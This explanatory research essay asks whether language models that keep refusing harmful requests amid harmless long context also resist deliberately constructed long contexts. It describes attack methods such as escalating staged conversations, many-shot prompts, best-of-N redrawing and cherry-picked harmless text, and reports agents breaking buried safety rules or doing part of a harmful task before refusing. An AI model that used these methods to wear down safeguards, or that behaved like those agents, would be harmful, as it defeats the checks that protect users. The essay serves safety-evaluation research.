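# Harmless Long Contexts and Contexts Built to Wear Down Refusals: Does Safety in One Predict Safety in the Other?

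## Two ways a context becomes long

Developers train large language models to decline seriously harmful requests, then check the training by sending such requests and counting how often the model declines. These test requests are usually short. In actual use, a request can arrive after a hundred pages of other material, which can change the model's answer. That material may be there by accident, or someone may have put it there to wear down the model's refusals. If a model that keeps refusing amid accidental clutter could be trusted to keep refusing under attack, developers would need only one test for both situations.

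The same harmful request, for working ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), could appear in three different contexts, each 50,000 tokens long. A context is everything a model reads before it answers: its standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and whatever its tools have returned. Models read text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Based on Anthropic's *Models overview*, 50,000 tokens is roughly 28,000 to 38,000 words, since a million tokens is about 555,000 words for one Claude model and 750,000 for another.

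One context consists of server logs. An engineer has spent the afternoon tracking down a fault with the model's help, the logs have piled up, and the ransomware request comes at the end. Nobody arranged the logs to influence the answer. Long context of this kind, incidental to the hazard, is *benign length*. (The request is as harmful as ever; "benign" describes only what surrounds it.)

Another kind of long context contains *selected harmless text*, innocuous prose that an attacker chose and pasted in, hoping the model would refuse less reliably when the request was surrounded by so much other text. A moderator who read every word would find nothing objectionable except the request.

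The remaining context is a staged conversation. It opens with legitimate questions about computer security and moves a little closer to the ransomware with each turn, which researchers call escalation. This is an example of *constructed length*, meaning long context that someone chose, wrote or arranged to make the model comply. The term also covers the many-shot prompting attack, a single prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

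### Three questions inside the word "adversarial"

Most people would call the staged conversation adversarial and the logs not, and the vocabulary works well enough until it meets the pasted prose. The trouble is that "adversarial" answers three questions at once. Who chose the context? Does its content bear on the request? Did someone try it against the model and keep it because it worked? The answers can come apart:

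| What precedes the ransomware request | Who chose it | Bears on the request? | Tried and kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from a day of debugging | Nobody | No | No |
| A security team's own notes on a ransomware incident | Nobody | Yes | No |
| Chapters of a novel, added to lengthen a test prompt | An experimenter | No | No |
| Chapters of a novel, pasted in once on a hunch | An attacker | No | No |
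| The one harmless document out of ninety that worked | An attacker | No | Yes |
| An escalating conversation copied from a forum, untried on this model | An attacker | Yes | No |
| The same conversation, rewritten after every refusal | An attacker | Yes | Yes |

As in the incident notes, content can be relevant to a hazard even when there is no attacker. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test suite for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), includes tasks roughly like this. An ordinary user makes an ordinary request, and the danger comes from the surroundings, such as sensitive details deep inside a long context. A test that uses only irrelevant text, such as server logs, covers the easy cases of benign length and misses the harder ones.

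The person who chooses the text need not be an attacker either. *Padding* is filler that an experimenter adds to a prompt to make it longer. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded prompts with random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles and descriptions of other tasks. They did not choose this text to make the model comply, so it can stand in for benign length. It may be an imperfect substitute, though, because ordinary work doesn't produce 50,000 random tokens.

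An attacker who can try many contexts and keep one that works can succeed much more often than the success rate of a single context suggests. Suppose that each of ninety harmless documents gives the attacker a 1% chance of getting the ransomware. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts works is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with $p = 0.01$ and $K = 90$, this chance is about 60%. A test that draws harmless documents at random can therefore correctly report a 1% failure rate for a model that an attacker with ninety attempts would beat more often than not, using documents from the same set. An *adaptive attacker*, who changes the next attempt based on the model's earlier answers, should do better still, since the formula doesn't account for learning.

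The winning document may have succeeded by chance, though. If all ninety were equally likely to work, it will probably fail on the next run. The attacker has found something reusable only if the documents differ in their effect. Simply repeating a request can produce a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 100 times each with no attack, and for half of the requests they got at least one answer that their judge scored as harmful.

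Bearing on the request is also a matter of degree. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded harmful requests with text that was innocuous in itself but produced with the request in mind. On one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 23.7% to 58.8%. Whether that text is more like the novel or the incident notes depends on how much a shared subject counts.

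### Long windows and short safety training

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, lists one million tokens for the company's current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. Instructions, earlier turns, documents and tool results all count toward the limit. Fifty thousand tokens fill about a twentieth of either window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

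Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. In this safety training, they show it good answers to harmful and harmless requests (supervised fine-tuning), then have it write its own answers and reward the behaviour they want (reinforcement learning). Most of the training material has been short. One example is WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests in plain and disguised wording. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) uses a sample of 6,000 training prompts from it, and a cut-off at 439 tokens removed only 33 of them.

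A newer and much larger case is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with a million-token window. In the fine-tuning mixture that teaches Beam its principles, safety data accounts for 1.62% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, so the average safety example is about a ninth as long as the overall average. Question-answering over long inputs accounts for 3.78% of the examples and 8.56% of the tokens, so those examples are on average about twenty times as long as the safety ones. At this stage, Beam learned to read long documents and to refuse from largely separate material. The reinforcement learning that followed was more varied, with multi-turn conversations, attacks and tool use, but most of its safety tasks were still single-turn.

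Besides lacking long contexts, safety training has included little tool use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the reinforcement learning meant to make them harmless consisted of chats without tool calls. Anthropic has since added tool definitions and more varied instructions to that training.

Developers had reasons to keep training examples short. Long examples take far more compute to process, which *SoLoPO* (2025) tries to avoid by collecting preferences on short texts and carrying them over to long ones. Training on short texts also seemed to work. *Instella* (2025) limited the last stage of its open model's training, on human preferences, to texts of at most 2,000 tokens, and the model still improved on long tasks. That improvement isn't direct evidence about refusals. Reflection AI also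 notes that the automated judges that supply rewards become less reliable as the input gets longer.

In a conversation, each turn depends on the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies, so the histories a model sees in deployment become less like the fixed set it trained on. *TRACE* (2026) concludes that a model may look safe on single harmful requests and still fail once risk has built up over several turns. This gap in the training data is a reason to test for such failures, but it doesn't prove they will occur, because good behaviour sometimes carries over to settings that training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on plain chats, in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, sharply reduced misconduct in simulated tasks where the model acted through tools.

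### Refusing, not refusing and doing harm

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the non-refusal rate is the rest. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as scored by a judge, usually another model but sometimes a person. Attack success is the stricter measure because a response that isn't a refusal can still be useless to the attacker.

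The two measures can give very different results. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases. When a judge model checked the answers for harmful content, it succeeded in 2.7%. For one of the three target models, they found that 31 of 50 answers simply translated the request back into English. They call both percentages "attack success rate", as other researchers do, so readers can't tell from the term alone what a researcher counted.

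Attack success has a weakness of its own, and it matters especially for long contexts. Here are invented results for one model on 100 harmful requests, sent once on their own and once after 50,000 tokens of logs, with 100 harmless tasks as a control:

| | Short prompt | After 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90 | 20 |
| Fulfils the request | 8 | 4 |
| Does neither (rambles, summarises the logs, stops) | 2 | 76 |
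| Completes the harmless control task | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

The model mostly stopped working on the long prompts, so the fall in attack success from 8% to 4% doesn't show that it became safer. Among the requests it still either refused or complied with, it refused 90 of 98 on the short prompts (92%) and 20 of 24 on the long ones (83%), so if anything its judgement got worse. That comparison is shaky, though, because the 24 requests it could still handle may differ from the other 76.

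Real systems can behave much like this. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smartphone-operating agents on risky screens, such as a payment page the user had not approved, and classed each next action as safe, unsafe or useless. One small agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, but it took the safe action only 19.0% of the time and did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5% of cases. That kind of harmlessness may well disappear when the next upgrade makes the agent more capable.

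Refusal counts can also be a misleading measure of safety. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that some agents looked safer on more complex tasks because they were unable to plan the tasks and refused as a result. Hadeliya and colleagues found that one model refused more often as padding increased, while its score on harmless tasks fell by half. They suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of those refusals.

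The remedy is a harmless control of the same length. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on office work, pairs every suspicious task with a matching legitimate one. Results from only one kind of task would be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.991 on safety but left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished. Four models from the Seed family finished over 90% of the legitimate tasks but took prohibited actions in 17% to 37% of the suspicious runs.

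### A strong and a weak form of the inference

A test with such a control can score each model by the share of harmful requests on which it withholds harmful help while still able to work. The inference from benign to constructed length then has two forms. In the *strong form*, a model that scores high on benign length will also score high on constructed length. In the *weak form*, models that score higher than others on benign length also score higher than others on constructed length, whatever their actual scores.

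Neither form implies the other. Suppose three models score 98%, 95% and 90% after server logs, and 40%, 30% and 10% after staged conversations. The weak form holds because the ranking is the same, but anyone who relied on the strong form would have released three unsafe models. Now suppose they score 99%, 98% and 97% after the logs, and 91%, 94% and 96% after the conversations. Every score is high, as the strong form requires, but the weak form fails because the ranking has reversed. A company deciding whether to release a model needs the strong form, while a buyer choosing between two models could rely on the weak one.

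The two forms also call for different evidence. A single model that stays safe after harmless text but fails in a staged conversation is a counterexample to the strong form. The weak form needs many models, each tested under both conditions with enough requests to tell the models apart. With 100 requests, a score of 98% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a ranking of models at 97%, 98% and 99% is mostly noise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates already fail because the numbers measure different things. Taking benign scores from one paper and attack scores from another would risk the same problem, since the papers may use different judges and different numbers of attempts.

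The weak form could also be true because some models refuse more reliably than others even when the prompt is one sentence, and they may keep that advantage in longer contexts. Benign and constructed scores would then rise and fall together across models, but the benign test would add nothing to what short prompts already show. To isolate the effect of length, one has to measure how far each model's scores fall below its score on short prompts, then check whether the models that lose least when harmless text surrounds a request also lose least when the text was written to wear down refusals.

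## What average-case tests can imply about deliberate attacks

Suppose a developer runs the server-log test with harmless control tasks of the same length, and the model passes. Each trial put a harmful request after a different stretch of logs, so the result measures how often the model fails, on average, over contexts from one source. An attacker needs only one context that works, and it can come from any source.

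Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the model gives harmful help when context $c$ comes before the request, and let $D$ be the distribution of test contexts. The test estimates the mean of $p(c)$ over $D$. The attacker wants the available context with the highest $p(c)$, whether or not $D$ would produce it.

A low mean failure probability limits how common bad contexts are within $D$. If the mean is 1%, then at most 2% of contexts can have a failure probability of 50% or more, since a larger share would push the mean above 1%. But the mean doesn't limit how bad the worst context is, and it gives no information about staged conversations if $D$ contains only logs.

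### Redrawing from the same pile

If a model gives harmful help with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the probability that it gives none in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

If the rate really is 1%, ninety attempts already favour the attacker. With 1,000 stretches of logs redrawn from the developer's own source, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. At 0.01% it is about 10%. A developer who wants to rule out rates above 0.01% needs about 30,000 clean trials, and a more patient attacker can undo even that:

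| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule out anything higher | Chance of a failure in 1,000 redraws | Chance in 100,000 redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | over 99.99% | near certainty |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 63% | near certainty |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 10% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 1% | 63% |

Both the developer's bound and the attacker's formula depend on independent trials. If the developer's 300 trials pair ten log files with thirty requests each, they sample only ten contexts, and the 1% bound is too low. The attacker's formula holds only if each redraw has an independent 1% chance of working for the attacker's request. At the other extreme, the model might always fail on 1% of requests and never on the rest. Redrawing would then be useless, because the result would depend only on the request.

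Reality probably lies between the two. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each request has its own probability of success on each attempt, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that still hold out after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, which is much slower than the exponential decline under equal risk. If a model passed its test with an average of 1% and $\alpha = 0.4$ (a value the paper uses in a simulation), an attacker with 1,000 attempts would still succeed on about 73% of requests, compared with nearly all of them under equal risk.

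Feng and colleagues tested their model on real attacks. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Extrapolating each request's observed rate gave an average error of 12.04 points and tended to underestimate the success rate, because it assumes that if the first 100 attempts at a request fail, all later ones will too. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters are specific to one attacker, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if any of these does.

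Repeating a request can also work, as Nguyen and colleagues found, and it works far more often with more repeats. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack, to five small open models. Their judge flagged Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer as harmful for 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it flagged at least one answer for 74.0%. Judging errors are unlikely to explain most of that increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 could produce a figure nearly that high by itself, but the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

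Repetition can also change how models rank, which matters for the weak form of the inference. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied at 1.6% on single answers, but Qwen was about ten percentage points safer after 10,000 answers. A buyer who compares models on one answer per request could easily miss this difference.

### Distance to the nearest failure

This arithmetic applies only to contexts in the developer's collection. Using logs to predict failures in staged conversations requires an assumption about how failures in one setting relate to failures in another. The best-developed assumptions of this kind come from research on image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture.

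An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a boundary separates the points that the classifier labels "panda" from the rest. A random change moves the image in an arbitrary direction, while an attacker picks the direction that reaches the boundary soonest. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random change has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the attacker's to alter the label, provided the boundary is not too curved. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, that is about 55 times as large. The gap arises because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so most of a random change does not bring the image closer to it.

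The analysis also covers attackers who can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. They need a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum, or about ten times when $m$ is 1% of $d$. By loose analogy, an attacker who can only choose among harmless documents may still be far more dangerous than random selection would be.

So a classifier can look sturdy under noise while sitting right next to a failure, which is bad news for the strong form. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same geometry. If the boundary is flat, the error rate in random noise fixes exactly how far away the nearest error is:

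$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, $\mu$ is the error rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The average-case error rate therefore gives, in effect, a worst-case measure, the distance from the original image to the nearest error. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a 3,072-value image is 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far.

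However, large gains on the average-case test bring much smaller gains against an attacker. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several neural networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction, and training on noisy images or on attacked images improved both measures on average. This supports something like the weak form for image classifiers, but it can mislead, as a picture of a panda shows. Noise caused the panda to be labeled "miniature poodle", and those errors implied that the nearest error of that kind was 0.246 away. An attack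 found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

Without a flat boundary, frequent failures under noise guarantee that there are errors nearby, but rare failures don't guarantee that errors are far away. The guarantee comes from a theorem about Gaussian noise that applies to any classifier: a given error rate limits how far a typical noisy image can be from an error. It doesn't limit how close an error can be, because a thin region of errors can reach almost to the image while taking up too little space for random noise to hit. The strong form needs the inference that fails, from rare accidental failures to safety under attack.

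There is experimental evidence for the spike. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task and found that ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between categories, where people also struggle, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacks to images the task could naturally produce, about 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled the ordinary ones. An average-case test may therefore be a better guide to attacks limited to natural material than to attacks that can use any input.

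The flat-boundary assumption probably doesn't hold for text contexts, and it isn't clear how to state it for them. A token either changes or stays the same, so there is no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every part of a paragraph. Texts with similar meanings can also carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model, rose from about one in a million to 19% on the worst of 25 rewordings.

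Gaussian noise moves an image a little in every direction, including the dangerous one, but ordinary long contexts may not. Server logs, for example, differ in timestamps and error codes, which may have no bearing on whether the model complies. A staged conversation varies things that do affect compliance. If ordinary contexts never move the model in the dangerous direction, testing on them can't show how close the boundary is.

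### Drawing out a rare behaviour

There is also a theory written for language models in particular. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Before the model reads anything, the ill-behaved source $P_-$ has weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the Beta distribution). They assume safety training can make this weight tiny but not zero. Each sentence of the prompt then shifts the weights towards whichever source was more likely to produce it.

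They prove that for any $\alpha$ above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as $P_-$. On a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1, it takes at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences to bring the model's expected score to within $\epsilon$ of a bad level $\gamma$. The number $\beta$ measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart: it is the least amount by which a sentence from $P_-$ raises the log-odds of $P_-$, on average.

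The proof also requires $P_-$ to score $\gamma$ or worse on average whatever prompt comes before it. It establishes that the prompt exists by constructing it from samples of $P_-$ itself, so each sentence tends to favour the bad source. The theorem therefore doesn't cover arbitrary long text.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama models, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. The same estimates put $\alpha$ below two in a hundred million, which is far too rare to show up in any ordinary test. Making the behaviour another thousand times rarer would add at most about a sentence and a half. As with the image classifiers, a huge improvement in the average case adds very little protection against someone who chooses the text.

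The estimates are rough, and they concern traits such as disagreeableness, not help with ransomware. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in for $P_-$. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences sampled from the copy, as the fitted values predicted. This shows that the mixture can be a useful description, at least for one older model and mild traits.

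In the extension to several turns, the attacker needs extra text to offset the model's own well-behaved replies, which become part of the context and shift the weights back. An early refusal in a staged conversation would then make later refusals more likely, unless the attacker can start again.

A simplified version of this updating, with hypothetical numbers, shows why two contexts of equal length might have opposite effects. If the odds that the model complies start at one to a million, and each piece of a staged conversation multiplies them by 1.5, they are just short of even after 34 pieces and better than even after 35. After 50 pieces, they are more than 600 to one in favour of complying.

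If each piece of server log multiplies the odds by exactly 1, the odds stay at one in a million however many pieces there are. Real text would vary, so suppose instead that 40% of pieces multiply the odds by 1.5 and 60% divide them by 1.5, which keeps the average multiplier at 1. The odds then behave like a gambler's stake in a fair game, and the chance that they ever reach even is at most one in a million. On such text, a model would look nearly perfect in a benign-length test at any length.

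Selected harmless text breaks this protection. An attacker who could tell which pieces raise the odds would need to look through only about 88 of them to find 35 that do. Each would be an ordinary piece of log, and together they would work as well as the staged conversation. (This assumes that a piece has the same effect whatever surrounds it, which is doubtful for real models.)

The main objection to this picture is dilution, the hypothesis that a request or rule has less influence on the answer as other text accumulates around it. Bayesian updating treats irrelevant text as no evidence, but a real model has to locate its safety rules and detect the harmful request within everything it has read. If irrelevant text makes that harder, it changes the odds. A multiplier of 1.01 per piece would bring them to even after about 1,390 pieces, with no attacker involved.

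Experiments, including studies of agents at work, can test whether dilution occurs. If it does, failures after harmless text are also evidence of vulnerability to attacks, since an attacker can add harmless text too. But a model that is immune to dilution could still stop refusing after 35 well-chosen pieces of text. Only tests with chosen text, such as those that vary the number of examples in a many-shot prompt, can measure how quickly such pieces work.

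### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since 2025, researchers have tried to learn more from small tests by measuring how close each trial came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces a given harmful output, even if that output never appears during the test. They transform these probabilities so that the highest ones tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They then fit a line through the ten highest values and extend it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

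In Jones and colleagues' tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Small samples can therefore help forecast rare failures. But Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt, though they note that real adversaries may.

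Later methods estimate the individual probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and reweight them by how likely the original model was to give them. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure, so it needs no altered model. Both methods could considerably strengthen a benign-length test by showing whether a model that refused after every log file was ever close to complying, but the estimates would still apply to log files and not to deliberate attacks.

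OpenAI has checked forecasts of this general kind against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour to predict its rate after release. The predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 comparisons. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the production system closely enough. Williams and colleagues also say that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

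They also ran a comparison relevant to the reverse inference, from hard prompts to ordinary use. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, replayed ordinary traffic predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave predicted it 54% of the time, close to chance. The comparison covered few categories and didn't examine long contexts separately. Still, it is evidence that results on hard, selected prompts and results on ordinary ones can change in different directions from one model to the next.

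Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that Jones and colleagues' forecasts can be far too low when the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of input, because the line then describes only the common inputs. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest chance of a reply opening with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme cases, given a large enough deployment. A developer therefore can't establish that the forecast is reliable just by showing that test contexts resemble real ones overall.

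One of their experiments comes close to testing a model on harmless long contexts and then deploying it under attack. They gave a small model a secret password and measured how likely various prompts were to extract it. When they fitted the forecast only to the mildest family of prompts and applied it to harsher ones, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Further training of the model reduced the error by a factor of nearly 60, but that training required samples of the harsher prompts, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

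## Experiments that surround a harmful request with harmless text

The direct way to test for dilution is to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests on their own, then how often it refuses them with harmless text added. Hadeliya and colleagues did this for agents, with up to 200,000 tokens of added text.

### Four agents and a lot of filler

Their requests came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks that require multiple steps and tools. One task asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The tools are simulated, so nothing reaches the internet. A grader gives each run a harm score between 0 and 1 using a rubric that covers, for example, whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. A judge model decides whether the agent refused. The benchmark also has harmless tasks, which serve as a control.

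The public test set contains 44 tasks, each in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest version, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call. All four agents could do these tasks without padding, so any failure on a long prompt would probably come from the padding.

The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other tasks. The articles matched the subject of the harmful task, such as articles on propaganda for a disinformation task. The other tasks came from AgentHarm itself and included harmful ones, so this padding wasn't entirely harmless, although the agent was instructed to ignore those tasks.

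The main results are for random tokens placed after the task:

| Agent | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rise from about 5% to about 40% | Falls to about a third | Falls from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fall from about 80% (endpoint unclear) | Drops sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Falls to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dip slightly, then jump near the window's limit | Rises a little, then returns to its starting level | Falls by 10 points |
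| GPT-5 | Stay very high up to 150,000 tokens | Low throughout | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The paper gives two different refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast with 200,000 tokens of padding. The rate is about 10% in the abstract, but the results section describes it as half the original 80%, which would be about 40%. Either would be a large drop. With 44 tasks, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the changes in Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano are both unlikely to be noise.

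Comparing refusal rates between agents is riskier. GPT-5 often declined by proposing a harmless alternative, which the usual judge missed, so Hadeliya and colleagues scored its responses using a stronger judge with stricter instructions. They also reached the models through commercial services that may add their own safety filters, and couldn't tell a filter's refusals from the model's.

### Lost ability contaminates both scores

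At first glance, padding made GPT-4.1-nano much safer. It refused eight times as often and did a third as much harm. But refusals can't account for the whole fall in harm. The share of tasks it didn't refuse went from about 95% to 60%, which would leave the harm score at 63% of its original level. Its score on harmless tasks halved as well, and if its ability to do harm also halved, the harm score would end up at about 32% of the original, roughly what happened. (This is only a rough check, because some of the lost harmless work may also have been refusals.)

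The extra refusals are also doubtful evidence that the model became more careful as the context grew. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its ability kept falling. Random tokens may instead have pushed it towards a stock refusal at some lengths and towards other useless answers at others.

Grok 4 Fast is a stranger case because it refused less, which suggests it became less safe, but also did less harm. Both changes could have happened because the agent lost track of its task, and so neither refused it nor carried it out. By 200,000 tokens, Grok scored zero on harmless tasks, so its results at that length are very weak evidence of whether it would help with a harmful task it could still perform.

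GPT-5's results come closest to what a developer would hope to see, but its harmless control stopped at 10,000 tokens because early results were stable and longer runs were expensive. Its refusals at 150,000 tokens may reflect sound judgement, but GPT-4.1-nano also refused a lot when it was confused. DeepSeek-V3.1's results are more informative because it kept most of its ability and its refusal rate changed little until it neared the limit of its context window. This padding therefore doesn't seem to have weakened its refusals much, though its refusal rate was already only 10% to 20% for most categories of harm.

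The timing of a refusal also matters. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had called at least one tool, and that the share grew with padding, especially for Grok. An agent might run the searches for a disinformation campaign and then decline to post the result. The judge counts this as a refusal, although the agent has done some of the work. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of agents on long tasks, some runs instead began safely and ended in unsafe completion.

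Rising refusals aren't always a sign of breakdown, though. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) sent models harmful requests that two automated attack methods had reworded, either alone or after unrelated documents or chat histories. Most of this filler was longer than 12,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.1% of the requests without filler, 49.0% after the documents and 43.1% after the chats. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the rate fell from 82.3% without filler to 75.9% after the documents and 79.9% after the chats.

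As a control, Lee and colleagues sent harmless questions that sound dangerous, and refusals of these stayed about the same or fell. They conclude that the filler made Gemini better at detecting the attacks. The control makes this better evidence than a refusal rate alone, since it rules out a general habit of refusing. Some loss of ability could still explain the result, because the same kinds of filler lowered Gemini's average score on 11 other tests by 9% and 20%. The rewording may also have been tuned to work on its own, so that putting any text in front of it makes it less effective.

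### Where the request sits

In the server-log example, the request comes last. In Hadeliya and colleagues' main results, the agent reads the task first, then up to 200,000 tokens of padding before it acts. When they put the padding before the task for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, the harm scores fell more slowly. They attribute this to the task being close to the point where the agent starts work. Few training texts require a model to connect words that are 100,000 tokens apart.

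A test that puts the request at the end may therefore be easier than one that puts it earlier. The model has just read the request when it answers, so it has little trouble finding what it should refuse. This is harder for an agent that receives its task first and then reads a large amount of tool output. The evidence for this is indirect, however, because the comparison of placements uses harm scores, which can also be higher when an agent stays more capable.

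Lee and colleagues found that, of the arrangements they tested, performance fell most when an unrelated chat history came after the question. They note that models tend to answer only the last message. In a safety test, a model that did this would respond to the last message and neither refuse nor fulfil the harmful request that came before it.

Safety rules written into the context also have a position. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied rules such as "ask before deleting any email". A user gives the agent a rule along with a task, talks to it about other things, then asks it to resume the task. They varied whether the intervening conversation was short or about 6,000 tokens long, and whether they repeated the rule at the end. They tested 103 scenarios, five times each.

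After a short conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs, whether or not the user repeated the rule. After a long conversation, the rate was 1.0% if the user repeated the rule and 12.4% if the user didn't. Four other large models from 2026 broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs when it appeared far back in a long conversation, and in 0.2% to 2.9% when the user repeated it. A test that used long conversations but always repeated the rule would have found no effect of length on GPT-5.5.

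This is a clear case of added harmless text doing damage, at a small fraction of the length Hadeliya and colleagues used. The effect may not carry over to requests for ransomware, because a model learns to refuse those in training and doesn't rely on a sentence in the context that it could lose track of.

### Real documents

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built their test from web documents. Paid workers searched for pages on sensitive subjects such as fraud or self-harm. For each context, they wrote three instructions that might draw an unsafe answer, and the researchers kept the one that seemed most likely to succeed. The test has 1,543 pairs of context and instruction, with contexts averaging 5,424 words. The contexts are relevant to the requests, but nobody tuned them against a model.

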